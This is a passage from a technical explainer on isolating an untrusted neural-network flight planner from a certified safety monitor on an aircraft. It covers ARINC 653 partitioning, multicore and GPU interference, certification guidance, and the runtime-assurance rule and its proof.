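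Within its windows, each partition runs its own tasks, which ARINC 653 calls processes. The process with the highest priority runs first and can interrupt the others. The planner might have a long, low-priority process that computes the path and a short, high-priority one that collects new positions. Scheduling by priority can lead to priority inversion, in which a low-priority task holds up a more urgent one. Rushby recounts that this caused communications between the 1997 Mars Pathfinder and its rover to break down. A similar mistake inside the planner's partition might make its path late, but it would take no time from the monitor.

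A fixed timetable also wastes time when the planner finishes early, because no other partition can use the rest of its window. An urgent event has to wait for the next window of the partition that handles it. In return, flight control starts at exactly 15 and 65 ms in every frame, whatever the planner does.

### Messages between partitions

Partitions exchange data through ports. A program writes to or reads from its own port, and the operating system carries the message along a channel that the system's designers set up in advance. Channels run in one direction, and according to Lukić and colleagues their senders and receivers can't change while the system is running. The designers can therefore keep unchecked paths from reaching flight control by giving the planner a single outgoing channel, to the monitor, and letting the monitor pass on approved paths.

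ARINC 653 has two kinds of port. A sampling port holds only the latest message. It suits the aircraft's position and the planner's path, because an old value is useless once a new one arrives. A queuing port stores messages in order until the receiver reads them, and loses none unless the queue is full. It would suit a list of faults for the maintenance crew, who need to see every entry.

A sampling port keeps returning its last message even if the sender has stopped working. ARINC 653 therefore supplies a validity flag with each reading. The flag changes to "invalid" when the message is older than the port's refresh period, which the developers set. Since the planner should send a path every second, the monitor's port might have a refresh period of 1.1 seconds. The flag shows only that a message is recent, so a path into a hillside is still marked "valid" if it arrives on time.

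One fixed period can be crude even as a test of age, because some values go out of date faster than others. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender states how long each value will remain accurate enough. If an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, and the reading has to be accurate to 0.5%, the reading is good for 500 ms. The cargo aircraft's position goes out of date much faster, since at 60 m/s a stored position is wrong by 6 m after 100 ms.

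### The health monitor

The health monitor deals with errors at three levels: a single process, a partition, or the whole computer, which the standard calls a module. Tables written before the flight set the response to each kind of error. For the cargo aircraft, they might include these entries:

| Level | Error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The path calculation misses its deadline | The planner's own error handler restarts the calculation |
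| Partition | The planner tries to write outside its memory | The kernel restarts the planner's partition |
| Module | The kernel finds that its own data are corrupt | The whole computer resets, and another computer has to fly the aircraft |

*Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations* (Krodel and Romanski, 2008) distinguishes a warm restart, which keeps existing data, from a cold restart, which reloads the program and resets all its data. If cosmic radiation has altered one of the planner's weights in memory, a warm restart could leave the damaged weight in place. A cold restart would replace it but take longer, because the planner would have to reload everything during its own 20 ms windows.

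Restarting may not help if the planner failed because of the terrain ahead, because it would receive almost the same inputs and might fail in the same way. A sensible design would count the restarts and leave the partition stopped after two or three. The planner's last path would then grow too old, the validity flag would change, and the monitor would give control to the backup.

In this example, the flight control partition always reserves time for the backup. Designers could instead start the backup only when needed, by switching to a second timetable in which simpler code replaces the planner. This would save processor time in normal flight. But Krodel and Romanski note that the switch can happen only at the end of a major frame, so the backup might not start for up to 100 ms.

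### Four faults in the planner

#### An endless loop

Suppose the planner enters an infinite loop at 35 ms. The timer interrupts it at 50 ms, and navigation starts on schedule. The loop resumes in the planner's next window and wastes that one too, but the monitor and flight control keep all their processor time.

The health monitor can restart the calculation when it misses its deadline. If that fails, the validity flag changes 1.1 seconds after the last path arrived. The certified monitor reads its port every 50 ms, so it detects the problem within 1.15 seconds of that path's arrival. The aircraft flies at most 69 m in that time. The timetable keeps the fault from spreading, and the validity flag lets the certified monitor respond to it.

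#### A write outside the planner's memory

Suppose the planner miscalculates a memory address and tries to write a number into the monitor's terrain map. The MMU blocks the write, so the map is intact for the monitor's next check, and the health monitor restarts the planner.

Memory protection doesn't stop the planner from damaging its own data. If the bad address had fallen inside the planner's partition, the write might have changed the planner's copy of the terrain without causing an error. The planner would then keep running and might propose a strange path.

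#### A flood of messages

A planner that sends thousands of paths through a sampling port in one window does no harm, because each path overwrites the one before and the monitor reads only the latest path when its next window opens. The time spent sending them also comes out of the planner's own window.

A queuing port would be a worse choice here. Suppose it can hold 20 paths and the monitor needs 1 ms to check each one. A full queue would take 20 ms to check, or four of the monitor's windows, so the newest path would not be checked until the fourth window, 150 ms after the first. Rushby suggests fixed quotas on the number or rate of requests a partition accepts from each of the others, and a sampling port in effect sets a quota of one.

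#### A plausible but deadly path

Finally, if the planner sends the path into the hillside, none of these mechanisms stops it. The planner hasn't overrun its time window or tried to write outside its own memory, so neither the timer nor the MMU intervenes. The path is recent, so the validity flag reads "valid", and the health monitor has no error to handle.

The safety monitor compares the path with the terrain and can reject the path. The isolation mechanisms don't make this comparison, but they ensure that the monitor has its full 5 ms and an undamaged map for it.

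### Who is responsible for the isolation

Several companies may supply the parts of such a system. The planner's developers might never meet the people who wrote the operating system. DO-297, RTCA's guidance for integrated modular avionics, therefore divides the work among six roles, which Krodel and Romanski describe in their handbook. On the cargo aircraft, the duties might look like this:

| Role | Duty on the cargo aircraft |
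|---|---|
| Platform and module supplier | Provides the computer and operating system, with evidence that they keep partitions apart |
| Application supplier | Develops the planner, the monitor or another program, and states how much time and memory it needs |
| System integrator | Sets the timetable, memory regions, channels and health monitor tables, and tests the programs together |
| Certification applicant | Seeks approval and is ultimately responsible for showing that the whole system complies |
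| Certification authority | Decides whether to approve it |
| Maintenance organisation | Maintains the system and the aircraft in service |

The suppliers can earn credit towards approval in stages. The platform supplier first tests the computer with its operating system. An application supplier then runs one program on it, with the memory and time it will have in flight. The integrator adds the other programs and then connects any other computers. Finally, the whole system goes into the aircraft. At each stage, the companies have to pass on their assumptions and limits as well as their products. For example, if the monitor's developers assume that a new position arrives every 50 ms, the integrator needs to know.

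With good partitioning, the tests of a single program should remain valid when the other programs are added. In their earlier report, though, Krodel and Romanski say that some low-level tests may need repeating on the full system.

Partitioning may also reduce the cost of recertifying a planner that its developers retrain every few months. Krodel writes that this saving is possible if a change stays within one partition and doesn't affect other partitions' memory or the timing of the system. New weights in a network of the same size could meet these conditions. A larger network that needed 25 ms per window would change the system's timing. Each half of the frame would grow to 55 ms and the worst computing delay to 85 ms, so the integrator would have to check the timing of every partition again.

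### How partitioning goes wrong

An operating system can provide every ARINC 653 service and still let the planner interfere with the monitor. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, points out that the standard defines the interfaces and functions of partitioning but does not assure that a particular computer achieves partitioning.

#### Configuration tables

The kernel enforces whatever the tables contain, including mistakes. If the integrator gives the planner a region that overlaps the monitor's map, the planner can overwrite the map without raising an alarm, because the MMU allows the write. A mistake in the health monitor's tables can be just as serious. If they specify a reset of the whole computer for a memory error in the planner, the planner can shut down the monitor by attempting a write that the MMU blocks.

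Lukić and colleagues try to avoid such errors by generating the tables automatically from a model of the system, which engineers can check before they build anything. A tool can easily detect overlapping regions, or a window whose period doesn't divide evenly into the major frame. But an error in the model would carry over into the tables, and even a consistent table might give the monitor 5 ms when it sometimes needs 6. Partitioning guarantees the window, but the developers still have to show that the work always fits into it. Krodel and Romanski call worst-case execution time "notoriously difficult to determine" in such complex systems.

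#### Shared drivers

A driver is the software that operates a device, such as the storage unit that holds the terrain database. If the planner and the monitor both use the driver directly, the planner might stop halfway through an operation and leave the device locked. The timer can take the processor away from the planner, but the device stays locked. The kernel could break the lock, but the device may be in an inconsistent state.

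Rushby recommends giving each shared device to a separate partition that manages it for the others. This partition has to be as trustworthy as the kernel with the device, since an error could mix up its clients' data or let one client block the others. It may also need to check commands before passing them on. The Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault sent garbage over a shared connection and an attached device processed it as a command to fire all the thrusters. For the cargo aircraft, the simplest precaution is to load the map into the monitor's own memory before take-off, so that the monitor doesn't need the storage driver in flight.

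#### Devices that bypass the memory protection

Fast devices often transfer data by direct memory access (DMA). The processor gives the device an address, and the device reads or writes memory by itself. On some computers these transfers don't pass through the MMU. A planner that can give such a device the wrong address could therefore make it overwrite the monitor's map, even though the planner can't write to the map directly. A fault in the device could have the same effect.

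The protection has to be in the hardware. Rushby suggests restricting the addresses that a device can physically reach, or connecting it to a private memory that the processor can also read. DMA can also disrupt the timetable. A long transfer that the planner starts at 49 ms may continue into navigation's window and slow navigation's access to memory. The designers must either prevent such transfers from overlapping another partition's window or show that the delay is small enough.

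Device interrupts cause a similar problem. If a faulty device interrupts the processor 10,000 times a second and the kernel takes 10 microseconds to handle each one, the monitor loses 0.5 ms of its 5 ms window. According to Krodel, ARINC 653 recommends polling, in which a program checks a device during its own window instead of letting the device interrupt.

#### The kernel and the hardware beneath it

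The kernel runs without the protection it imposes on the partitions. For example, when it copies a path from the planner to the monitor, it must check the length. Otherwise, it could overwrite the monitor's other data with an overlong message.

Kernel faults can also disable the safeguards against runaway programs. Many computers have a watchdog timer, which intervenes unless software keeps resetting it. On the Magellan spacecraft, a design fault in the kernel led to a program getting stuck in a loop that only reset the watchdog. Other components eventually restarted the computer. Rushby therefore argues for a small kernel that does little more than keep partitions apart, with most operating system services running separately inside each partition. A bug in the planner's copy of those services would then affect only the planner.

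Even a perfect kernel relies on the MMU. Krodel and Romanski warn that some processors have no error detection on the registers that hold the MMU's settings. If radiation flips one bit there, the hardware could direct the planner's ordinary writes into another partition's memory. One remedy is to keep a second copy of the settings and compare the two regularly.

### The partitioning analysis

Partitioning analysis is a systematic search for such gaps. Engineers list every resource that two partitions share, consider how a fault in one partition could reach another through it, and identify the mechanism that should prevent this. For the planner, the list might begin as follows:

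| Shared resource | What a faulty planner might do | Protection to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Overwrite the monitor's map | MMU tables with no overlapping regions |
| Processor time | Run past the end of its window | A timer that only the kernel can set |
| Message channels | Send too many paths, or paths that are too long | A sampling port and a length check in the kernel |
| Storage driver | Lock the device or flood it with requests | A separate device partition with quotas, and a private map for the monitor |
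| DMA | Direct a transfer into another partition's memory | A hardware limit on the addresses a device can reach |
| Health monitor | Cause one error after another | Responses that affect only the planner's partition |

Krodel and Romanski would extend the list to every type of memory, including queues and on-chip registers, and to the effects of hardware failures. They also want engineers to trace which programs depend on each shared resource. The trace provides evidence for the separate common-cause analysis, which looks for single faults that could disable both the planner and the monitor.

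The engineers then test the protections by replacing the planner with a program written to misbehave. It might loop forever, try to write to every address outside its partition, execute forbidden instructions and send messages as fast as it can. While it runs, they compare the monitor's outputs and timing with those recorded when the planner's partition was empty. Any difference beyond the agreed tolerance is evidence of a gap in the protections. This test applies Rushby's criterion directly. The test program doesn't need to resemble the real planner, so the results should hold for later versions of the planner.

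Tests can't cover every combination of faults, so NASA (1998) developed a formal model of partitioning. The model is based on methods from computer security and can serve as a starting point for mathematical proofs about a design.

On a single-core processor, only one partition runs at a time, which makes the analysis much simpler. VanderLeest and Wright (2022), writing for Rapita Systems, describe partitioning on such computers as well understood. The main complication for timing is the cache, a small, fast memory that the partitions share. The planner can displace the monitor's data from the cache, and the monitor can then run more slowly in its next window.

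The results apply only to the computer the engineers analysed. Krodel and Romanski note that two systems can implement the same feature in very different ways, and so have different weaknesses. The platform supplier can begin the analysis before the planner exists, but the integrator can complete it only once the final programs, drivers and tables are in place.

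## Keeping the isolation on multicore processors and accelerators

The cargo aircraft's timetable works because only one partition runs at a time. But chips that can run a neural network quickly usually have several processor cores, which run programs simultaneously, and often an accelerator such as a graphics processor (GPU), which does the network's many multiplications in parallel. The cores share other parts of the chip, so a program that uses those parts heavily can slow down programs on other cores without overrunning its own window or touching their memory.

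Developers may have little choice but to use multicore processors. In *Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns* (2019), a study for the FAA, Andersson, Chaki and de Niz note that many vendors don't offer single-core chips.

Suppose the cargo aircraft gets a chip with four cores and a GPU that share main memory. Navigation, the monitor and flight control keep their windows on core 0. The planner moves to the other three cores and the GPU, where it can run continuously instead of for 20 ms in every 50 ms.

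### What a slowdown does to the monitor

The monitor has a 5 ms window that opens 10 ms into the frame. If it needs 2 ms when nothing else is running, a slowdown has these effects:

| Slowdown | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ms | Finishes at 12 ms |
| Twice as slow | 4 ms | Finishes at 14 ms, with 1 ms to spare |
| 2.5 times as slow | 5 ms | Finishes just as the window closes |
| Three times as slow | 6 ms | The kernel stops it at 15 ms with a sixth of the work left |

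In the last case, the monitor can finish in its next window, at 61 ms. This is 49 ms later than usual, and the aircraft flies another 3 m in that time. One late result hardly matters, but if the slowdown persists, every check takes two windows. A monitor that restarts with fresh data in each window would then never finish a check.

The health monitor could treat a missed deadline as a failure and have the backup controller take over. This is safe only if the backup runs on time, and it runs on the same core. If the backup needs 6 ms of flight control's 15 ms window when undisturbed, a threefold slowdown raises this to 18 ms. The planner could then delay both the monitor and the backup, which would undermine the independence that justified the planner's level C.

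The delay could also come over difficult terrain, where the aircraft most needs the monitor, because a planner that compares more candidate paths there will use the memory most heavily.

### How programs on different cores slow each other

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) uses the term "interference channel" for a property of the chip that may let one program disturb another.

With four cores, the planner can keep pushing the monitor's data out of the shared cache while the monitor is running, as well as between its windows. Suppose a read takes 5 ns from the cache and 100 ns from main memory. If 20,000 of the monitor's reads that normally come from the cache must all go to main memory, they take 2 ms instead of 0.1 ms, and the whole check takes 3.9 ms.

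Main memory also adds delays. It consists of banks, each of which can have only one row of data open at a time, and switching rows takes extra time. If the planner keeps reading other rows in the bank that holds the monitor's map, the monitor's row may be closed each time the monitor needs to read it. Many memory controllers also serve requests for open rows first. This makes memory faster on average, but it favours a network loading long runs of neighbouring weights over a monitor looking up scattered points on a map.

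On very simple hardware, engineers can bound the delay. Pedroni (2026), in *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures*, proves that each critical memory access waits at most (N − 1) × L, where N is the number of cores and L is the time one memory access takes. With four cores and 100 ns per access, the limit is 300 ns. A monitor that makes 10,000 such accesses could wait a total of 3 ms, so its 2 ms check could take the whole 5 ms window.

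The proof assumes, among other things, that memory has only one bank and that each address has only one possible place in the cache. Few chips fast enough for a neural network are likely to meet those conditions. The GPU would also compete with the cores for memory, and it can issue many requests at once.

The interconnect carries requests between the cores, the memory and the devices. When several requests arrive together, some have to wait, even if they are for different memory banks. The FAA warns that this can change when data arrives and the order in which the chip carries out transactions. Heavy traffic from outside the chip can also overload the interconnect.

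Input and output also become harder to schedule. On a single core, designers could keep the planner's data transfers out of the monitor's window, but a planner that runs all the time can start a transfer at any moment. If the two programs share a network port, the monitor's decision may have to wait behind the planner's data.

The GPU has its own scheduler, which doesn't follow the aircraft's timetable. When the kernel's timer stops a program on a core, any job the program has already sent to the GPU keeps running. In this example the GPU also reads from the same main memory as the cores, so it can slow the monitor even while the planner's three cores are idle.

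### Measured slowdowns on accelerators

*VUDA* (2026) tested two programs sharing the GPU of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. One was a neural network that labels street scenes, and the other drew graphics 60 times a second. The neural network had 33.33 ms to process each image. It missed that deadline 80.1% of the time with ordinary time sharing, and 61.6% of the time with the best of seven settings for priority and time slices.

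The network met its deadlines only when four of the GPU's eight groups of cores were reserved for it and the software also changed how work reached the GPU. With both changes, all 1,861 measured runs finished in time, the slowest in 31.61 ms. Changing only how work reached the GPU made the network miss every deadline. In a separate test, dividing the cores alone hardly changed the median time.

This is a big improvement but weak evidence for certification. The measurements came from three 20-second runs. Even if every measurement were independent, 1,861 successes would show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 600, with 95% confidence.

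Much larger slowdowns are possible. Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, cite a 2022 study in which sharing a single group of GPU cores made a program up to 100 times slower.

Rare delays are harder to find. In *TimeWall*, Amert, Tong and colleagues timed a pedestrian detector over 25,000 video frames on an NVIDIA Titan V. Copying an image to the GPU never took more than 77 microseconds as measured on the GPU. Measured from the processor that requested the copy, 99.95% of copies finished within 200 microseconds, but the slowest took 5.2 milliseconds. They traced the delays to NVIDIA's software library but could not find the cause because its code is closed.

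A single delay of that length would use up the monitor's whole window, so the monitor should not depend on a GPU. It shouldn't need one just to compare a path with a stored map. But the developers can't use these measurements to predict how much a busy GPU would slow a monitor on an ordinary core. That slowdown depends on the chip, the monitor and the competing programs, so the applicant has to establish it for the actual computer.

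### What an applicant has to show

*Multi-core Processors* (2016), also known as CAST-32A, sets out the main concerns. It is a position paper from the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of regulators from several continents, and is explicitly not official policy. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's AC 20-193 (2024) turned it into formal guidance with nearly identical wording. Each describes one acceptable way to comply, and applicants may propose another.

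The guidance applies if a chip has at least two active cores and either the chip or any program on it is at level A, B or C. A light drone with everything at level D would escape it. The cargo aircraft's monitor is at level A, so all the objectives apply:

| Subject | What the applicant must show for the cargo aircraft |
|---|---|
| Plans | Which chip, cores and software the aircraft uses, and which features can change their behaviour in operation |
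| Settings | A documented configuration that meets the timing requirements, including clock speeds and the division of the cache |
| Interference | Every channel that could affect a program, with verification of the chosen remedy |
| Capacity | That worst-case demand for memory and the interconnect does not exceed what is available |
| Software timing | That every program works correctly and finishes in time while all the others are running |
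| Data exchange | That programs on different cores exchange data correctly, with tests that exercise each exchange |
| Failures | A way to detect failures of the chip and contain their effects |

The applicant also has to write a summary of how the design meets these objectives.

Robust partitioning is the most valuable property to prove. For time, it requires that no partition use more than its allotted time on its core, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. If the platform achieves this and the equivalent for memory and other resources, the developers may test the monitor and determine its worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, unless they can show that they have dealt with the interference affecting the monitor, they must test the monitor on the real chip with all the final software running. They would have to repeat those tests whenever they retrained the planner, because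 each new version could change the monitor's timing.

Both agencies make an exception for a graphics processor that works under the control of another core, but only if conventional data buses are the sole link between the two. The exception doesn't apply if they share memory, a cache or an interconnect, so it doesn't cover the GPU in this example. The research proposal *Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems* (Anderson, Smith and colleagues, 2020) notes that the FAA had already approved GPUs for cockpit displays. Using one to plan the flight path is more demanding.

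The guidance also doesn't cover chips that move programs between cores during operation, or that run two programs on one core through simultaneous multithreading. The easiest course is to turn both features off.

### Protecting the monitor on a shared chip

Developers can combine several remedies, which differ in how much performance they cost and how much they help the applicant to prove:

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence it can provide | What remains |
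|---|---|---|---|
| Idle the other cores during critical windows | Planner's processor time | Timing close to that of a single core | GPU jobs and data transfers still in progress |
| Partition the cache | Less cache for each program | Proof that the planner can't evict the monitor's data | Memory and interconnect delays |
| Limit memory bandwidth | A slower planner | A calculated limit on delay, if the hardware is simple enough | Traffic that the limiter doesn't count |
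| Reserve the GPU for the planner | Unused GPU capacity | Proof that no other program waits for the GPU | Memory that the GPU shares with the cores |
| Put the monitor and backup on a separate processor | Extra hardware | A simple timing analysis without the planner | Shared data, sensors and power |

If the planner's three cores idle during the monitor's window, each loses 5 ms in every 50, or 10% of its time. Protecting flight control in the same way raises the loss to 40%. Idling the cores lets the developers use much of the familiar single-core analysis, but they must also prevent the planner from starting a GPU job or data transfer that might still be running when a protected window opens.

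Operating systems can partition a cache by page colouring, which means choosing memory addresses so that each program's data go to a different part of the cache. Some processors can also divide the cache in hardware. Both methods reduce interference in the cache, but they leave the planner with less cache, so it must fetch more data from main memory and may cause more interference there.

A bandwidth limiter counts the memory accesses from each core and pauses a core that exceeds its allowance. Suppose each of the planner's three cores may make 5,000 accesses during the monitor's window, and each access can delay the monitor by at most 100 ns. The total delay is at most 1.5 ms, so the check takes no more than 3.5 ms. However, this restricts each core to a tenth of the 50,000 accesses it could make in that window with the memory to itself. The GPU also needs its own limiter, since counters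 on the cores don't register its traffic.

New tools may help with the evidence. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) combines a formal model of the hardware, which identifies possible interference channels, with a learned analysis that finds the code most sensitive to them. A compiler then rearranges the program's memory accesses to reduce the load on those channels. Anderson and colleagues proposed measuring a program's execution time while "enemy" tasks, designed to cause as much interference as possible, run alongside it. As in a partitioning analysis that assumes a misbehaving program, the results should hold for later planners unless one causes more interference than the test tasks.

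### What a hypervisor adds

A hypervisor is software that makes one computer behave like several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. This is convenient for a learned planner, since developers often write GPU software for Linux. The planner could run under Linux on three cores while the monitor ran under an ARINC 653 operating system on core 0. But Linux would still be part of the planner's software, so the developers would have to justify using it at level C.

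The hypervisor can give the planner's virtual machine direct access to the GPU. A separate memory management unit for devices can then keep the GPU's transfers away from the monitor's map.

Timing is more difficult. Andersson and colleagues point out that designers of virtual machines have traditionally aimed for high throughput, which can make the worst case slower. They found that delays from hardware shared between cores break existing isolation techniques, and that developers lacked verified hypervisors to support a claim of isolation. A hypervisor can enforce some of the remedies above, for example by assigning memory or pausing cores, but it doesn't replace them. It also has to be at level A, like any other partitioning software on this aircraft.

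### Sharing an accelerator between partitions

Reserving a GPU for one partition can waste much of it. Bakita and Anderson found that an image-recognition network used only 40% of a GPU's core groups on average. The planner might therefore have to share its GPU with other functions, such as perception.

James Anderson's group at the University of North Carolina has worked on this problem since 2020, when it wrote a proposal with the aircraft manufacturer Northrop Grumman. The group at first planned never to let two partitions use an accelerator at the same time. TimeWall implemented this by giving each partition exclusive use of certain cores and GPUs during its time window.

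Interrupting a GPU job is often impossible or too slow, so TimeWall has a forbidden zone at the end of each window. If a job can take up to 3 ms, the partition may not start it in the last 3 ms and has to wait for its next window. With a 20 ms window, this could leave the GPU unused for up to 15% of the time. In one test with much shorter windows of 0.5 ms, forbidden zones took up to 80% of the time.

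In the experiments, a program that deliberately launched work near the end of its window had no noticeable effect on its neighbour when TimeWall enforced the forbidden zones. A watchdog timer also suspended any program whose launch took too long. Switching the GPU between partitions took about 0.1 ms.

But Amert and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement relies on a programming convention. Each program has to request the check before it uses the GPU, and nothing forces it to. This is a serious weakness for an untrusted planner, because a bug might make it skip the request.

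The group then turned to dividing the GPU's cores. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs* (Bakita and Anderson, 2023) introduced a tool that restricts each job to chosen cores and works on NVIDIA GPUs made since 2013. *Predictable GPU Sharing in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Ali, Tong and colleagues, 2024) combined this tool with TimeWall so that partitions could use different parts of one GPU at the same time, which the original proposal had ruled out. The combined method fits each job to the cores that are free. It cut the worst-case time urgent tasks spent waiting for less urgent ones by up to 50%. However, the analysis assumes that copying data takes no time and that other techniques make memory access predictable.

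Anderson, Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems* that TimeWall kept flight-critical tasks isolated from auxiliary ones on a simulated quadcopter, and that the group was at the time moving the system to a physical drone.

In 2025 Bakita and Anderson released nvtaskset, which divides a GPU's cores between unmodified programs. They also found that NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service can put two programs that are each allowed half of the GPU onto the same half and leave the other idle. A memory error in one program can also crash the others. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU divides both cores and memory in hardware, as *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) explains. But Bakita and Anderson report that only top data-centre GPUs have it, and that it makes 9% of the cores on an A100 unusable.

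Nvtaskset enforces its core boundaries in hardware, so unlike TimeWall, it doesn't rely on programs to respect them. But it still uses the Multi-Process Service, so one program's memory error can crash the programs running alongside it, and it doesn't divide the GPU's main memory. It might suit a planner and a perception program that can safely fail together, but it could not support a claim that they are independent.

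Closed hardware also remains an unresolved concern. In 2020 Anderson and colleagues planned to use AMD's GPUs because the software for them was open, and argued that no design could be truly safe on a foundation whose behaviour was unknowable. The group's later tools are for NVIDIA's GPUs, and the unexplained 5.2 ms delay shows that their concern was reasonable.

### Moving the monitor to its own processor

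The alternative is to move the monitor, the switch and the backup controller off the planner's chip. CAST describes a "safety net" as a set of protections designed on the assumption that a microprocessor will misbehave, and the FAA suggests considering one independent of the multicore chip.

This gives up part of IMA's savings, because the aircraft has one more computer to house, power and maintain, but each function still doesn't need its own box. The extra computer can be modest. The monitor uses 2 ms in every 50, so a processor five times slower could do the same work in 10 ms. If sending data between the computers added another 10 ms to the response, the aircraft would fly 0.6 m further.

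Running the monitor on its own processor makes the evidence for isolation much simpler. The planner has no access to the monitor's cache, memory or interconnect, and the developers can analyse the monitor as a program on a single core. They could also choose a lockstep processor, in which two cores run the same software and the hardware compares their results. The multicore guidance exempts the interactions between such cores. The comparison catches many random hardware faults, but it won't catch a software mistake because both cores would make it.

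The guidance is also less demanding for the planner's chip if nothing on it is above level C. The objectives on total capacity and on containing chip failures no longer apply. The applicant may skip the interference analysis, provided the safety assessment doesn't require robust partitioning and the developers test all the software together. To qualify, the developers would have to move navigation and the rest of flight control off the chip as well if those were at level A or B.

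The separate processor's biggest advantage is protection against common-cause failure. If the multicore chip overheats, resets or has an undiscovered design fault, the planner may stop, but the monitor and the backup can keep running. This requires that the backup's commands to the control surfaces and the monitor's position data bypass the multicore chip, and that the two computers have separate power supplies. Even then, a faulty sensor or wrong map that both computers rely on could cause errors in both at once.

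The extra computer is probably worth adding to a cargo aircraft of several tonnes. A small drone may have no room for one. Its developers could instead idle the other cores during the monitor's and backup's windows, though this would slow the planner.

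## Designing the monitor and calculating when it must take over

Isolation lets the monitor run on time whatever the planner does, but designers still have to decide when the monitor should take over. It must act early enough for the backup to turn the aircraft before it reaches a boundary, but if it takes over 10 km away, the planner can't do much flying near any boundary. An exact rule determines when to take over, and engineers can prove that this rule keeps the aircraft inside its limits as long as five assumptions hold.

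### Safe states and recoverable states

The rule refers to the aircraft's state, a list of numbers that describes the aircraft at one moment well enough to predict its motion. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for speed.

The safe set, S, contains every state that breaks none of the stated safety limits. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a function φ that is negative only when the aircraft breaks the limit:

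S = {x : φ₁(x) ≥ 0, φ₂(x) ≥ 0, …}

For the boundary, φ(x) is the distance left before the aircraft reaches it. Other functions might measure height above the terrain or remaining fuel.

A state can be safe now and still make a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is heading for a wall at 20 m/s. It needs 40 m to stop. If the wall is 30 m away, the car has broken no limit yet, but it can no longer stop in time. If its speed is v in m/s and its distance from the wall is d in metres, the car can stop in time only if v² ≤ 10d.

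The recoverable set, R, leaves such states out. It is the part of S from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe from then on:

R = {x : if the backup takes over at x, the aircraft stays in S at every later time, under every allowed disturbance}

A disturbance is anything that pushes the aircraft off its predicted course, such as wind. It is "allowed" if it stays within a limit the designers have stated.

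The recoverable set depends on the backup as well as the aircraft. A backup that never banks more than 30° needs more room to turn than one that may bank 45°, so fewer states are recoverable. The viability kernel is the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve.

The "from then on" condition is hard to check because nobody can simulate an endless flight and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Designers therefore look for a small set of states that they already know to be safe indefinitely. For fixed-wing aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a clear area. Designers then need to show only that the backup reaches the circle within a fixed time and stays in S on the way. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines the recoverable set in this way. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the backup of an uncrewed aircraft also needs a way to land.

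The names vary between authors. Hobbs and colleagues call S the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set".

### The rule and its proof

The monitor applies a precise version of Sha's test. It accepts a command only if, under every allowed disturbance, the aircraft will still be in the recoverable set when the monitor can next act. Otherwise, it gives control to the backup. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a simple version without disturbances, which predicts the next state, accepts the command if that state is recoverable, and applies the backup if it isn't. The aircraft must also stay in S between checks, because it could otherwise cross the corner of a forbidden area and leave before the next check.

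The rule checks only the next fraction of a second, so the monitor may accept a path that becomes unsafe later. Suppose the boundary is 3 km away and the planner's path crosses it. The aircraft can follow that path for about 30 seconds before it has to turn, and in that time the planner will send about 30 more paths, any of which might be better. A monitor could instead check the whole path and reject it immediately, which would give more warning but also cause unnecessary takeovers.

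A stricter version of the rule ignores the planner's path. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, assumes that the untrusted controller might issue any command. The backup takes over if any command could carry the robot out of the recoverable set within two monitoring periods. The rule allows two periods because one may pass before the next check and another before the backup first runs. For the cargo aircraft, whose monitor runs every 50 ms, two periods last 100 ms, in which it flies 6 m. Even the worst command can hardly begin to bank the aircraft in that time, so a monitor that ignores the path has to take over only a few metres sooner.

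The proof that the rule works is an induction, which shows that if the aircraft is in the recoverable set at one check, it will be there at the next one too:

1. **Start.** The monitor gives the planner control only when the aircraft is in R.
2. **If the monitor accepts a command,** the rule ensures that the aircraft stays in S until the next check and is in R when that check comes.
3. **If the monitor rejects a command,** the backup flies. The aircraft was in R, so it stays in S. It also stays in R, because from any point along the backup's manoeuvre, the rest of the same manoeuvre keeps the aircraft safe.

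Whichever decision the monitor makes, the aircraft is in R at the next check. The same reasoning applies at every later check in the flight. Since R is part of S, the aircraft never breaks a limit.

*SOTER* gives a fuller proof for a monitor that runs periodically. The proof covers four cases, depending on whether the planner or the backup is flying and whether the monitor switches between them. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of induction to argue that an aircraft with a neural network controller could meet two criteria of the US military's airworthiness handbook that would otherwise be impractical to satisfy.

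### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on five premises:

| Premise | What it means for the cargo aircraft |
|---|---|
| Bounded dynamics | The aircraft can roll to a 30° bank within 3 s and hold its speed in the turn, and the wind never exceeds 15 m/s |
| Bounded sensing error | The measured position is within 30 m of the true one |
| A correct and punctual monitor | The monitor applies the rule without mistakes and always finishes in its time window |
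| A working switch and backup | The switch passes on the backup's commands, and the backup flies the turn that the designers assumed |
| A complete safe set | Every state that is dangerous breaks at least one stated limit |

None of these premises concerns the planner, so the developers don't have to list its failure modes. The monitor responds in the same way to a planner that misreads a valley, one with a corrupted weight and one that sends random numbers, because the monitor's decision depends only on where the aircraft will be at the next check. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) likewise separates the safety guarantee from the command generator. Zheng and colleagues recommend the same basic arrangement for systems that contain large pretrained models.

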